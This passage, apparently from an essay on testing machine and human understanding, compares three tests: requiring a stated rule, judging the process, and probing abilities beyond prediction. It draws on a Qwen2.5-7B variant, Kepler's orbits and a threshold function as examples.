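Requiring an explicit rule is useful in practice because other people can check, correct and use a stated rule. As a test of understanding, it is too strict for people, who can speak their first language fluently without being able to state its grammar. It is also too lenient, because the table would pass if someone added an entry that answers "What is the rule?" with "greater than 58". The version of Qwen2.5-7B that learned only to state concepts would usually pass too, although it couldn't use them to predict.

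Judging the process handles both cases more sensibly. It excludes the table, with or without the extra entry, and credits someone who reliably checks for a peak or a valley but can't describe doing so. However, it is hard to decide which processes are right. Fitting ellipses and calculating forces both predict orbits, and it would be strange to say that Kepler, who fitted ellipses, understood nothing about orbits.

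A tester can also check what the solver can do besides predict outputs. Baer and colleagues draw on an account that treats understanding as a set of abilities. On this account, prediction is evidence of understanding, but no single ability captures all of it. Vafa and colleagues asked their model about forces because Kepler's ellipses give a planet's path but not the force on it. Treutlein and colleagues asked theirs to invert functions and combine them. For the threshold function, a tester could ask what f(65) would be if the cut-off moved up by ten. A model that uses the rule can work out that the answer is 0, whereas the table has only the old output, 1.
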